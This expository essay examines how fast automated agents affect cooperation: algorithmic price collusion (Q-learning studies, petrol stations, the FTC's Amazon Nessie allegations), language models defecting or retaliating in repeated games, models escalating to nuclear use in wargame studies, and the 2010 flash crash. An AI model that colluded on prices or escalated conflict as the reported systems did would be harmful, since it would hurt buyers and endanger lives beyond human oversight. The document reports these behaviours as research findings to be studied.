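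In this setting, fast reactions combined with rare revisions rule out endless defection, which is always an equilibrium in an ordinary repeated game. For two standard models of demand, the monopoly price is the only outcome. With more prices to choose from, both firms earn more than they would under competition, and at least one eventually earns close to the monopoly profit or more.

The argument requires that each firm can quickly work out the other's rule by trying a few prices, and that firms base their choices only on the rules currently in force. When Lamba and Zhuk drop the second assumption, they find many more equilibria, some with lasting conflict. The two-price version applies to prisoner's dilemmas in general, so the delivery and retail agents could benefit from it too, but only for actions that each can observe reliably.

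### High prices by accident

Prices can also stay high when neither program reacts to the other. Conjeaud and colleagues describe a mechanism for this that Banchio and Mantegazza identified in 2023. In their description, each Q-learning program has no information about its rival's price and learns only how much its own prices have earned.

Two such programs, each choosing between a high and a low price, can cycle between the two. While both charge the high price, both earn well and their estimates for it rise. Eventually one tries the low price at random and earns more, and soon both charge it. Profits fall, and so do both programs' estimates for the low price. Each program revises only the estimate for the price it is using, so its estimate for the high price does not change. In both programs, the low-price estimate drops below the high-price estimate at about the same time. Both then return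 to the high price, and the cycle starts again.

Neither program deters the other, so giving more weight to future payoffs would make no difference. The same is true of the biased learning that Dou and colleagues found among simulated traders.

Timing matters because if only one program switches to the high price, it loses customers to the program still charging the low price and learns that the high price is bad.

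### Updates at random times

In most simulations, pricing programs update their prices either simultaneously or strictly in turn. Conjeaud and colleagues instead let them update at random times. Each of two firms updates according to its own Poisson process, and whenever one does, the other also updates with probability q. The firms always update together at q = 1 and independently at q = 0.

Conjeaud and colleagues measure collusion with an index that is 0 when average profit is at the competitive level and 1 when it is at the monopoly level. In their simulated market, a unit costs 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. Where the programs had no information about rivals, they could choose only among 20 evenly spaced prices, so competition alone could produce an index of up to 0.043. The researchers count any index below that as non-collusive.

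They also tested for retaliation. After training, they forced one program to cut its price, recorded how both reacted, and checked whether a clustering method could tell these reactions apart from those of untrained programs. The table summarises the results at the two extremes of q.

| What each program uses | Always updating together | Updating independently |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the rival | Collusion, if the programs rarely experiment | Index comparable to competition |
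| Rival's average price since its own last update | High index, clear retaliation | Index barely above that of programs choosing at random, hardly any retaliation |
| Rival's current price | High index, clear retaliation | Index still very high, consistent retaliation |

In a further test, two programs with no information about each other made 100,000 updates together and then switched to independent updates. Before the switch, they alternated between high and low prices. Afterwards, they failed to return to the high price simultaneously and ended up mostly charging the low price.

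Asynchrony weakens collusion in all three settings, but least when each program can see its rival's current price. Seeing an average instead makes retaliation harder to learn, probably because the average hides when a cut happened. A small cut that has lasted all day can produce the same average as a large one made an hour ago. The theory of noisy monitoring shows that players who choose their punishments carefully can benefit from delayed evidence, but these programs did not learn to do so.

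Faster monitoring could undo much of the protection that random timing gives buyers. The probability q can also represent how reliably a program notices a rival's update and responds immediately. A seller that continuously scans its competitors' websites raises q and sees their current prices, and both changes favour collusion. Any remaining gaps in monitoring give sellers a chance to cheat. The repricing service repricer.com advises sellers to make their most aggressive moves outside business hours, when most competitors aren't adjusting their prices.

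The results come from simulations with two firms and one kind of learning program, and the tests of retaliation used only ten runs for each value of q. Both firms updated equally often on average, so the experiment doesn't cover the unequal speeds that Brown and MacKay study. Conjeaud and colleagues see their findings as an argument against rules like Western Australia's, which make petrol stations change prices at the same time once a day.

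### Petrol stations and online shops

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Harrington (2024) names the analytics company a2i Systems as the maker of one widely adopted program. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought such software, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in pricing behaviour that suggested a station had adopted it. Most of these changes happened around the time the software became widespread.

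Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from those that don't, for instance because their local market is already changing. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions at company headquarters to predict adoption at individual stations. They found that margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with a local competitor. Where exactly two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted.

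If the software only predicted demand better, it should have raised margins at stations without competitors too. The results therefore suggest that it weakened competition, but they don't show how. They are consistent with learned retaliation, or with two fast programs following simple copying rules. They fit the coercion model less well, because in that model a single fast station should be able to raise prices by itself. If both stations bought the same program, its supplier may also have played a part. Dorner considers centralised pricing services a more immediate concern than programs that learn to collude independently.

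Online prices are better evidence for the effect of unequal speed. Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers in that category. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. The fastest retailers responded quickly when slower ones changed a price. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

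This is the pattern their model predicts, though retailers also differ in other ways that affect prices, such as the loyalty of their customers. To estimate the total effect, Brown and MacKay fitted the model to the data and simulated the same market with all five firms setting prices simultaneously. Compared with that simulation, unequal speeds raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and reduced consumer surplus (what buyers gain beyond the price they pay) by 4%. These estimates depend on the model's accuracy, since nobody observed the market without the fast programs.

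Brown and MacKay also cite a 2025 study by Byrne and colleagues that comes closer to an experiment. After a legal settlement, one petrol retailer could no longer quickly observe and react to rivals' prices. The study found that the resulting differences in speed raised prices. Slowing a single seller may therefore hurt buyers.

### Amazon's price matching

In September 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states sued Amazon. The suit covers much more than pricing software, but two of its allegations closely resemble the petrol station example.

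The first concerns price matching on goods that Amazon sells itself. According to the law firm BCLP, the complaint describes a program that copies other retailers' price changes, both up and down, to avoid a market where rivals keep undercutting each other. A passage quoted by GeekWire alleges that an Amazon executive believed the program had worked as planned, by disciplining retailers "who dare to discount". The FTC also says that Amazon can detect price changes for thousands of popular products within hours, almost anywhere on the internet.

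Amazon replies that it matches other retailers' low prices because customers want low prices, and that the FTC "has it backwards". Both sides could be right about what the program does. Matching gives shoppers the lower price now, but it also gives other retailers less reason to cut prices later. In the coercion model, if one firm instantly matches whatever its rival charges, the only equilibrium is the collusive price, because the rival effectively sets the price for both firms and picks the one that suits both best.

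The second allegation concerns a program called Project Nessie. According to Insurance Journal (2023), the complaint claims that Amazon began testing it in 2010 to find products on which other online stores would follow a price increase. If they followed, Amazon kept the higher price. The FTC says this brought in more than a billion dollars, and Courthouse News gives the period as 2014 to 2019. If competitors didn't follow, the program returned the item to its normal price, according to a press report republished by the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2023). This would have kept the loss from a failed increase small, as in the case of the petrol station whose rival follows within a minute.

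Amazon told Insurance Journal that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" Nessie, which it stopped using years ago. It says the purpose was to keep price matching from driving prices down to unsustainable levels. For example, former employees quoted in the press report said that Amazon and other retailers would match a Target sale, then stay stuck at the sale price after Target's sale ended because they were still matching each other. According to the report, Nessie was used in such cases and also to raise ordinary prices, so Amazon's explanation may be true of some increases without answering the FTC's claim about the rest.

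Tacit collusion is hard to challenge under US law because the usual charge, price-fixing, requires an agreement. The FTC (2023) instead calls Amazon's Nessie algorithm an unfair method of competition, and challenges the company's wider policies against discounting as unlawful maintenance of a monopoly.

In autumn 2024, Judge John Chun allowed the case to proceed but dismissed some of the states' claims (Fortune, 2024). He held that the allegations about price copying could amount to a violation if proved. The trial was pushed back to 29 March 2027 (MLex, 2025, *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*), and in October 2026 the judge refused to delay it further (Koenig, 2026, *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*). Amazon asked him the same month to drop the Nessie claims (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*). By the start of December,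 the two sides were still opposing each other's attempts to narrow the trial (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Says Amazon Can't Cut Delivery From Antitrust Trial*).

### Undercutting cycles

Sellers that react quickly can also keep undercutting each other. In 1988, Maskin and Tirole analysed two sellers who take turns setting prices and respond only to the rival's current price. Their model can produce either steady high prices or a price cycle.

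Suppose the two petrol stations pay €1.50 a litre for fuel, and drivers always choose the cheaper station. If both charge €1.60, one can drop to €1.59 and take all the customers. The other replies with €1.58, and so on. Near €1.50, another cut earns almost nothing, so one station does better by jumping back to a high price, even though it loses its customers for a turn. The other then raises its price to just below that, and the undercutting resumes. Each would prefer the other to jump first, so the price can stay at the bottom for a while.

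Harrington notes that petrol prices in real markets often behave this way, rising sharply and then falling gradually. Musolff (2024), as summarised by Brown and MacKay, found similar pricing rules among independent sellers on Amazon. These rules undercut a rival and then reset to a higher price.

Each price cut in such a cycle is the seller's most profitable move at the time, not a punishment. The cycle is a partial failure of cooperation. The sellers would earn more if both held the high price, but over the whole cycle they still earn more than if they always charged close to cost.

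Speeding up the whole cycle needn't change the average price, because the stations spend the same share of time at each level. The average changes if only part of the cycle speeds up. If programs cut the price by a cent every second but a manager has to approve each reset, the price falls from €1.60 to €1.50 in ten seconds and stays there until a manager is next at work.

### Faulty rules

Other extreme prices come from bad instructions rather than a failure of cooperation. When cooperation fails, no seller can do better by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs. A station that stops undercutting by itself, for example, loses its customers. A seller with a faulty rule, however, could save money by rewriting it. The matching programs left behind by Target's sale are closer to this second case, because no retailer had chosen to stay at the sale price, and one retailer could end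 the episode by raising its price if the other programs followed.

In a better-known example from 2011, two Amazon sellers priced the same book about flies based on each other's prices. According to Brown and MacKay, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its own at 1.270589 times the first's. Either rule could make sense by itself, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.268 each time both sellers had updated. The price eventually reached nearly 24 million dollars.

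This was not collusion, since neither seller could profit from a price that no one would pay. Brown and MacKay point out that it was also not an equilibrium. Either seller could have done better by adding a price ceiling. The same fault would push prices down if the product of the sellers' multipliers were below 1, and the price would keep falling until it reached any floor the sellers had set.

At that rate of growth, a book that starts at 100 dollars takes about 52 rounds to reach 24 million dollars. The owners have more than seven weeks to notice if the programs update once a day, but less than a minute if they update once a second.

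## What is lost when there is no time to deliberate

People need time to notice a runaway price and correct it. The general argument that speed harms cooperation is also about lost time:

1. When one party appears to have cheated, cooperation survives only if someone interprets the act, considers an innocent explanation and chooses restraint.
2. Fast interaction leaves no time for this.
3. Fast interaction therefore harms cooperation.

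The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but much depends on who is supposed to deliberate and when. A language model can write out its reasoning before it picks a move. A person can review what the agents have done and step in. A designer can decide in advance how an agent should respond when its partner seems to cheat. Speed affects these three kinds of deliberation very differently.

### Who runs out of time

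In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) timed two OpenAI models as they played economic games. GPT-4o, which answers directly, took 1.85 seconds on average, while o1, which reasons before answering, took 25.89 seconds. The table compares these with other response times. Its last column gives the number of exchanges the delivery and retail agents would complete in that time, at one every three seconds.

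| Who responds | Time | Exchanges completed |
|---|---|---|
| The fastest trading programs | microseconds | 0 |
| A student reacting to a defection in Friedman and Oprea's experiment | 0.62 seconds | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.85 seconds | 0 |
| o1 | 25.89 seconds | 8 |
| A person reading a 1,000-word log | about 4 minutes | about 80 |
| A manager who checks once an hour | up to an hour | up to 1,200 |

Both models are old, and how long a newer one takes depends on how much reasoning its operator allows. But the second premise is clearly more accurate for people than for models. If both agents ran on something like o1, they would trade about twice a minute and could reason at length before every move. The manager would still find about 140 finished exchanges after an hour. Speed rules out this kind of reasoning altogether only in settings like high-frequency trading, where rivals react millions of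 times faster than o1.

### Forgiving without knowing why

The first premise is too strong, because a simple rule can show restraint without interpreting anything. Generous tit-for-tat, for example, plays tit-for-tat but forgives each defection with a fixed probability. With the delivery and retail agents' payoffs, an agent gains 2 points by cheating and loses 3 when the other retaliates, so very patient players can forgive one defection in three without making cheating profitable. When both players forgive at this rate, a mistaken defection leads to two more defections on average, instead of an endless exchange. The rule takes almost no time to apply because its designer worked it out in advance.

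A program can also try to work out whether a defection was deliberate. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, tested this with simulated agents that are not language models. In their prisoner's dilemma, chance sometimes flips a player's move, so a player who meant to cooperate may defect. One kind of agent assumes every move was intended. The other estimates what its partner meant to do and learns how its partner tends to react.

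An agent needs a lot of prior trust in its partner to excuse a single defection as an accident. If chance flips a fraction ε of moves, the agent should attribute the defection to chance only if it was already more than 1 − ε sure that its partner meant to cooperate. With 5% noise, it must have been more than 95% sure.

At that noise level, pairs of agents that estimated intentions cooperated more than pairs that didn't. At 10% the two kinds did about equally well. Between 10% and 15%, cooperation among the agents that estimated intentions collapsed to 25%, while cooperation among the others declined gradually. Mahadew and Shock attribute the collapse to beliefs that reinforce each other. An agent that looks several rounds ahead has to consider whether its partner will stay cooperative throughout. A partner with a 95% chance of staying cooperative in each round has a 77% chance of doing so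 for five rounds and a 49% chance for fourteen. Once that chance falls below half, real hostility becomes the more likely explanation for a run of defections. The agent then retaliates, which gives its partner real evidence of hostility.

Two agents may therefore end up in conflict even though each judges the other correctly at every step. More computation wouldn't necessarily help, because neither is misreading its evidence. Estimating intentions remained an advantage against tit-for-tat, which has no beliefs that could spiral, until noise reached 25%.

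### People in a hurry

The argument also assumes that more time to think makes people more cooperative. The best-known experiments on this suggested the opposite. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012), people in groups of four decided how much money to contribute to a common project. Those told to decide within ten seconds gave more than those told to wait at least ten seconds. Rand and colleagues concluded that people may cooperate by intuition, and that reflection can suppress that impulse.

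Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) repeated one of these experiments in 21 laboratories for a *Registered Replication Report*. About two thirds of the people under time pressure missed the deadline, and the result depends on whether the analysis includes them. The table shows contributions under time pressure minus contributions after a forced delay, in percentage points.

| | Original study | Replication |
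|---|---|---|
| All participants | 8.6 | −0.4 |
| Only those who kept to the time limits | 15.3 | 10.4 |

The replication's full-sample estimate, which showed practically no effect of time pressure, is the better guide. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but dropping the slow responders undoes this. People who decide within ten seconds may be more generous than people who don't, whatever the deadline.

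This is only indirect evidence about restraint. Each participant made one anonymous decision, and nobody had cheated them beforehand. A few extra seconds alone at a screen are also very different from a day in which a manager can telephone the other firm. The experiments give no reason to think haste by itself makes people selfish, but they don't test what people lose when they have no time to make enquiries.

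### Models that reason before they answer

Early results suggested that reasoning makes language models cooperate less. Li and Shirado had models from four companies play a one-off prisoner's dilemma 100 times each. The table shows how many times each model cooperated.

| Model without reasoning | Cooperated | Reasoning counterpart | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | o1 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 |
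| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | The same model with extended thinking | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |

GPT-4o also became less cooperative when Li and Shirado asked it to reason in steps. In a one-off public goods game, where four players choose whether to contribute to a shared project, it contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% of the time after reasoning in fifteen steps.

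In a one-off game, defecting always earns more, so reasoning may simply have helped the models find the higher-scoring move. Repeated interaction depends on whether a model that reasons also recognises the value of future cooperation. Li and Shirado came closer to testing this with ten rounds of the public goods game. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. However, the models did not know at the start that the game would repeat, so they had little reason to consider later rounds.

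In more recent models, time to reason has a much smaller effect on the overall amount of cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models nearly always defected in one-off social dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned first. In the repeated versions, Gemini 3 Flash earned 63% of the possible gain from cooperation when it reasoned first and 65% when it did not. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, mostly in games of ten rounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with its thinking mode and 28.5% without it, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rates with and without thinking were within half a percentage point of each other.

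### Reasoning after a betrayal

Overall cooperation rates are a poor measure of restraint, because restraint matters mainly after a partner has defected. Affonso found very little restraint in those cases. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 83.6% and 0.3%. Both models could write out their reasoning before each move, so lack of time doesn't explain this. But these rates pool many kinds of opponent, including programs that always defect, and forgiving those would have been a mistake.

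*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models can tell which opponents deserve forgiveness. Five small open models played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against programmed opponents, some generous and some extortionate. The three reasoning models were 49 percentage points less likely to cooperate after an opponent had exploited them than after mutual cooperation. The two models without built-in reasoning were 7 points more likely to cooperate after exploitation. They also cooperated about as much with extortionate opponents as with generous ones, so they were easy to exploit rather than restrained.

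What a model reasons about may matter more than whether it reasons. Jung and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt reminding models that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total score. For one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, the gap between its cooperation with generous opponents and with extortionate ones then grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. The reminder did not help a model without built-in reasoning. A designer can write such a sentence once, and the agent needs no extra time between moves to benefit from it.

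*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with and without written reasoning in much longer games. Seven models played four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the models were given more of the history. For example, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when given the last two rounds, but only 21% when given the last 80.

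Removing the written reasoning generally reduced this decline. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round without reasoning and in 6.9% of rounds with it. Liu and colleagues chose this game because it was the hardest for that model. In the other three games, the model cooperated in every round even with reasoning and an 80-round history. They suggest that when models reason in writing, they tend to list past defections, which makes another defection easier to justify. When they replaced 78 of the 80 remembered rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation, cooperation largely recovered.

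This problem arises sooner at machine speed, because the delivery and retail agents accumulate an 80-round history in four minutes. If old defections in the record make models less forgiving, the two agents could stop cooperating long before anyone looks at the log.

Liu and colleagues also trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning that looked ahead to later rounds. With an 80-round history, its cooperation in a trust game rose from 35% to 100%, although the examples came from a different game. But 98% of the examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned mainly to cooperate. Nearly perfect cooperation between copies of the same model also doesn't show that the model would still punish a partner that cheats.

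Fast agents can sometimes restore cooperation without outside help. In the repeated quantity game run by Yao and colleagues, the experimenters made one player suddenly overproduce. The other player, a language model, retaliated by raising its output from 3.75 to 5. When the first player then cut its output to 2.5, well below the cooperative level, the model immediately returned to 3.75. This was a single run, and the experimenters supplied the conciliatory move, so it shows that a model can accept such a move but not that it would make one.

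### Flash wars

Military crises are the hardest case for fast automated agents, because a mistaken retaliation can kill people and no later move can undo it. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre warns of a "flash war", in which automated forces on two sides would react to each other faster than commanders could follow, as trading programs do in a flash crash, and could escalate a clash that neither government wanted. No authority can halt a war the way a stock exchange can halt trading.

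Scharre also tells the story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Petrov doubted the report because a real first strike would probably involve far more missiles, the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. He reported a malfunction, and he was right. A faster computer with the same satellite data might well have reached the wrong conclusion sooner. Petrov's judgement was valuable because he had information from outside the system and enough time to use it.

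An essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes how something similar could happen in cyberspace. Suppose one state uses AI agents to attack networks and another uses them for defence. The attacking agents might learn that aggressive attacks work better, while the defending agents learn that hitting back works better than blocking. Without human oversight, each side's adaptation could provoke the other into attacks with serious effects outside the networks. The scenario is plausible, but the essay gives no evidence of how likely it is.

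In a RAND Corporation wargame, human players commanded forces with varying degrees of automation. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. This is some evidence for Scharre's concern, though a single exercise with invented forces cannot show how often such escalation would happen.

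In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight fictional nations. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models were not short of time, and some of the reasons they gave for their actions appealed to deterrence or the advantages of striking first. Like the experiments on betrayal, this suggests that a model can reason its way into conflict, so giving it longer to think is not a reliable safeguard.

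### When automatic retaliation deters

Removing deliberation from a crisis may also help deter an attack. A government that stops to think may decide not to retaliate, and an attacker may count on that. An attacker who knows that retaliation is automatic can't count on it. A trigger strategy deters in the same way, and both depend on false alarms being rare enough. False alarms are more dangerous between nuclear powers, which might not survive the occasional mistaken punishment that two traders can.

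But retaliation can be certain without being fast. If a country's missile submarines can survive a first strike, its leaders can wait until they are sure an attack has happened, and the attacker gains nothing from the wait. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) describes an unusual case, a partly automated system called Perimeter that the Soviet Union built to make sure it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. The system left the final decision to officers in a bunker. According to people who worked on it, one purpose was to give the leaders more time to deliberate, so that they would be less likely to launch missiles on an uncertain warning for fear of losing the chance to retaliate.

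Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) casts some doubt on deterrence between automated decision-makers. Payne had recent language models play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflict escalated faster when both sides' threats were credible. Models may behave differently from governments, but this is a reason not to assume that two AI systems will deter each other just because each reliably carries out its threats.

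Cyberattacks put pressure on defenders to respond quickly, because an intruder can keep stealing data until someone reacts. An automatic defence can close a connection or cancel a password within milliseconds. This cuts the attacker's gain and does little lasting harm if the alarm was false. An automatic counter-attack is much riskier, because it may hit the wrong target and give the other side a real reason to retaliate.

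### A pause and someone to call

The argument that speed harms cooperation by leaving no time to deliberate is therefore weak when it refers to the agents' own reasoning between moves. Simple rules can forgive mistakes instantly, and models that reason at length often don't forgive them at all. The argument is much stronger when it refers to human review, provided that the reviewer can get information the agents lack and has the authority to stop them from retaliating. Someone also has to decide in advance when the agents should stop and ask for review.

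The retailer could arrange this with little disruption. Its agent could handle isolated suspicious answers with generous tit-for-tat, but suspend trading and call a person whenever two arrive within a minute. If one honest exchange in 10,000 looks like cheating, as before, and these false alarms are independent, this would happen by chance only about twice a year. A broken database, by contrast, would produce many bad answers in a row, so the agent would call the person when ringing the delivery company was most useful. The suspension would also deter cheating, since a delivery agent that sent a stream of stale answers would gain only a few points before trading stopped.

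A pause works here because neither company can do the other much harm while trading is suspended. If the person takes an hour to respond, each side loses 3,600 points and can then resume trading. A country that suspects an incoming attack can risk waiting only if its forces would survive the attack. If they might not, most of the deliberation has to happen before the crisis, when governments decide which weapons to build and which decisions to leave to machines.

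## Flash crashes and cascades among automated agents

It is prudent for the retailer's agent to suspend trade and call a person after two suspicious answers within a minute, but this rule can cause trouble once many agents use it. Suppose the delivery company's agent needs the retailer's forecasts to plan its routes. When the retailer's agent suspends trade, the forecasts stop, and the delivery agent sends less accurate route times to its other customers. Those customers' agents soon receive two suspicious answers within a minute and suspend trade too, which cuts off whatever they supplied to their own partners. A broken database at one company could therefore halt trade across a whole network before anyone answers a call.

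This is a cascade, which differs from a breakdown of cooperation because no agent in the example cheats. The companies may all expect to deal with one another for decades, so a longer shadow of the future would not help. In a cascade, rules that make sense individually combine into a loop, as they did when the two Amazon sellers' prices for a book about flies rose to nearly $24 million.

### How a disturbance grows

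The simplest model of a cascade has one parameter, k, the average number of reactions that each reaction triggers in the next round. A single disturbance then leads to kⁿ reactions in round n. If k is below 1, the cascade dies out after 1/(1 − k) reactions, including the initial disturbance. That total is ten when k is 0.9. If k is above 1, the cascade grows until it runs out of agents, money or something else it needs.

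If each round multiplies a disturbance by k = 1.1, the disturbance grows about 13,800-fold in 100 rounds. That takes 100 days at one round a day and ten seconds at ten rounds a second. At one round a day, it doubles about once a week, so someone who checks it every morning has many chances to stop it while it is small. At ten rounds a second, it doubles every 0.7 seconds and reaches its limits long before a person who needs a minute to respond can do anything.

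One way to estimate k is to multiply the number of agents that see a reaction by the chance that each of them reacts in turn. If twenty agents are watching and each has a 4% chance of reacting, k is 0.8. If thirty are watching, k is 1.2, though no agent has changed its behaviour. Testing each agent separately would therefore not reveal that k had risen above 1.

In this model, speed affects only how long the rounds take. In practice, speed may also raise k, because a fast agent may react before it can check whether the first reaction was a mistake.

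### Echoes of a single mistake

Small cascades also occur in repeated games. If one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, each defection produces exactly one more, so k is 1. The chain of defections continues at the same size until another mistake interrupts it. If mistakes keep happening at random, the pair eventually spends a quarter of its rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half with only one side defecting. With the delivery and retail agents' payoffs, each side then averages 2.25 points instead of 3. These long-run shares don't depend on how often mistakes happen or how long a round lasts.

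Speed matters here only because someone outside the game has not sped up. Sandberg (2018), discussing speed more generally, observes that nothing would change if everything sped up equally. During an echo, the two sides together earn 5 points per exchange instead of 6. Two firms that exchange once a month lose a point or two before a manager asks what is going on, while the two agents can lose 1,200 points before their manager's hourly check.

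A more forgiving rule ends the echo without a manager. The table compares how different rules play out when both agents follow the same one and one agent defects once by mistake.

| Rule | What follows the mistake | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Alternating defections until the next mistake | 1 point per exchange |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one defection in three | Two more defections on average | 3 points on average |
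| Contrite tit-for-tat | One retaliation | 2 points |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | One round of mutual defection | 5 points |

Under generous tit-for-tat, k falls from 1 to 2/3. A contrite player does not hit back when its partner retaliates for the player's own mistake. This rule loses the least of any in the table, but the player has to know that it made the mistake. An agent can find a stale answer in its own log, but if its partner misread an honest answer, the agent will find no mistake there.

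Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 points and switches after earning 0 or 1. If one player defects by mistake, that player defects again in the next round and the other switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both return to cooperating. With these payoffs the rule is slightly too lenient, because a player who defects deliberately gains 2 points and loses 2 in the next round, which is a small net gain for any discount factor below 1.

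In larger groups, sharing information about defections can turn an echo of retaliation into a growing cascade. Suppose agents tell one another about every defection, and five of them each decide at random whether to forgive the defector or retaliate. If each forgives one defection in three, every defection triggers an average of 3.3 more. To keep that average below 1, each agent must forgive more than 80% of the time.

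But they can't forgive much more than that, because deterring a cheat still takes an average of at least two thirds of a retaliation, as it does between two players. With five agents retaliating, the right amount of forgiveness is therefore between 80% and about 87%. However many partners take part, k has to be at least 2/3 to deter cheating and below 1 for mistakes to die out. If the gain from cheating exceeded the loss from a single retaliation, no amount of forgiveness would satisfy both conditions. The group would then need a rule that distinguishes justified retaliation from a first offence, so that punishing a cheat does not provoke further punishment.

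### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known cascade among automated agents started in the E-mini, an entirely electronically traded futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of US shares. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators of futures and securities. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues reconstructed E-mini trading from records that identified the accounts on both sides of every trade. The times below are New York time.

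| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, and the exchange automatically pauses trading |
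| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| 3:08 | The price is almost back to its level before the fall |

The market was already nervous. In *Crash Cart*, a statement on the report, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) blamed worsening economic news from Europe and said sellers were struggling to find buyers by mid-afternoon.

The fund wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. On most days this is a reasonable way to sell a large holding discreetly, because heavy trading usually means there are many buyers. But the program also sold faster whenever volume rose, whatever the reason.

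At first, fast traders bought many of the contracts. They make money by buying and selling continuously while holding little, which limits their losses when prices change suddenly. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts among more than 15,000. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, roughly a twentieth of the fund's order. Once they had bought as much as they were willing to hold, they had to sell, often to another fast trader with the same limit.

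According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, traders passed the same contracts back and forth, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. This accounted for about 49% of all trading in the seconds before the pause, and each resale still counted as volume. Over the whole episode, volume per minute was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day. A program that sells a fixed share of volume sells more when volume rises, as though the market could absorb it.

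Other firms spread the fall to the stock market. When the E-mini became cheap relative to the shares in the index, they bought E-minis and sold the shares, or funds that held them. This trading usually keeps prices in the two markets close together, but that afternoon it passed the selling pressure from E-minis to shares.

By 2:45:28, buy orders for the E-mini had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the price fell 12.75 index points in about half a second when several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts. Those contracts were worth roughly $55 million, in a market that traded more than $250 billion that day. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened from 0.25 to 6.5 points.

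### Five seconds without trading

As a safeguard, the exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds if a chain of automatic sell orders was about to move its price by more than six points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the price at which trading restarted.

The E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and it rose 6.4% in the 23 minutes after the pause. Many shares recovered later than the futures. Small investors had left orders with their brokers to sell if a share fell to a certain price, and the fall triggered those orders when few buyers remained. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

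CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to supply the missing buy orders. The timing supports this, and so does the behaviour of the large sellers. In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues show that investors who were reducing their holdings kept selling heavily after trading resumed, so an end to the selling does not explain the recovery. Low prices might have attracted buyers soon even without the pause, and there is no way to test this.

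The five-second pause gave the traders' programs time to place orders before the next trade, and a few people may have stepped in too, but it was too short for anyone to read much of a log. In the previous section's example, the retailer's agent stopped so that a person could gather information by telephone. A short interruption may be enough to stop a loop driven by the speed of trading, but settling a dispute over whether a partner cheated requires someone to find out what happened.

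### Who caused it

According to the 2014 version of the paper, fast traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by competing with slower traders for the last few contracts at a given price. On the three days before the crash, fast traders made about 34% of all purchases in which the buyer accepted a seller's standing offer, but about 58% of those for the last 100 contracts before a price rise. They buy just before the price goes up and sell just before it goes down, which adds a little to each movement. Shortly before the pause on 6 May, as the price dropped sharply, they also quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier in the decline.

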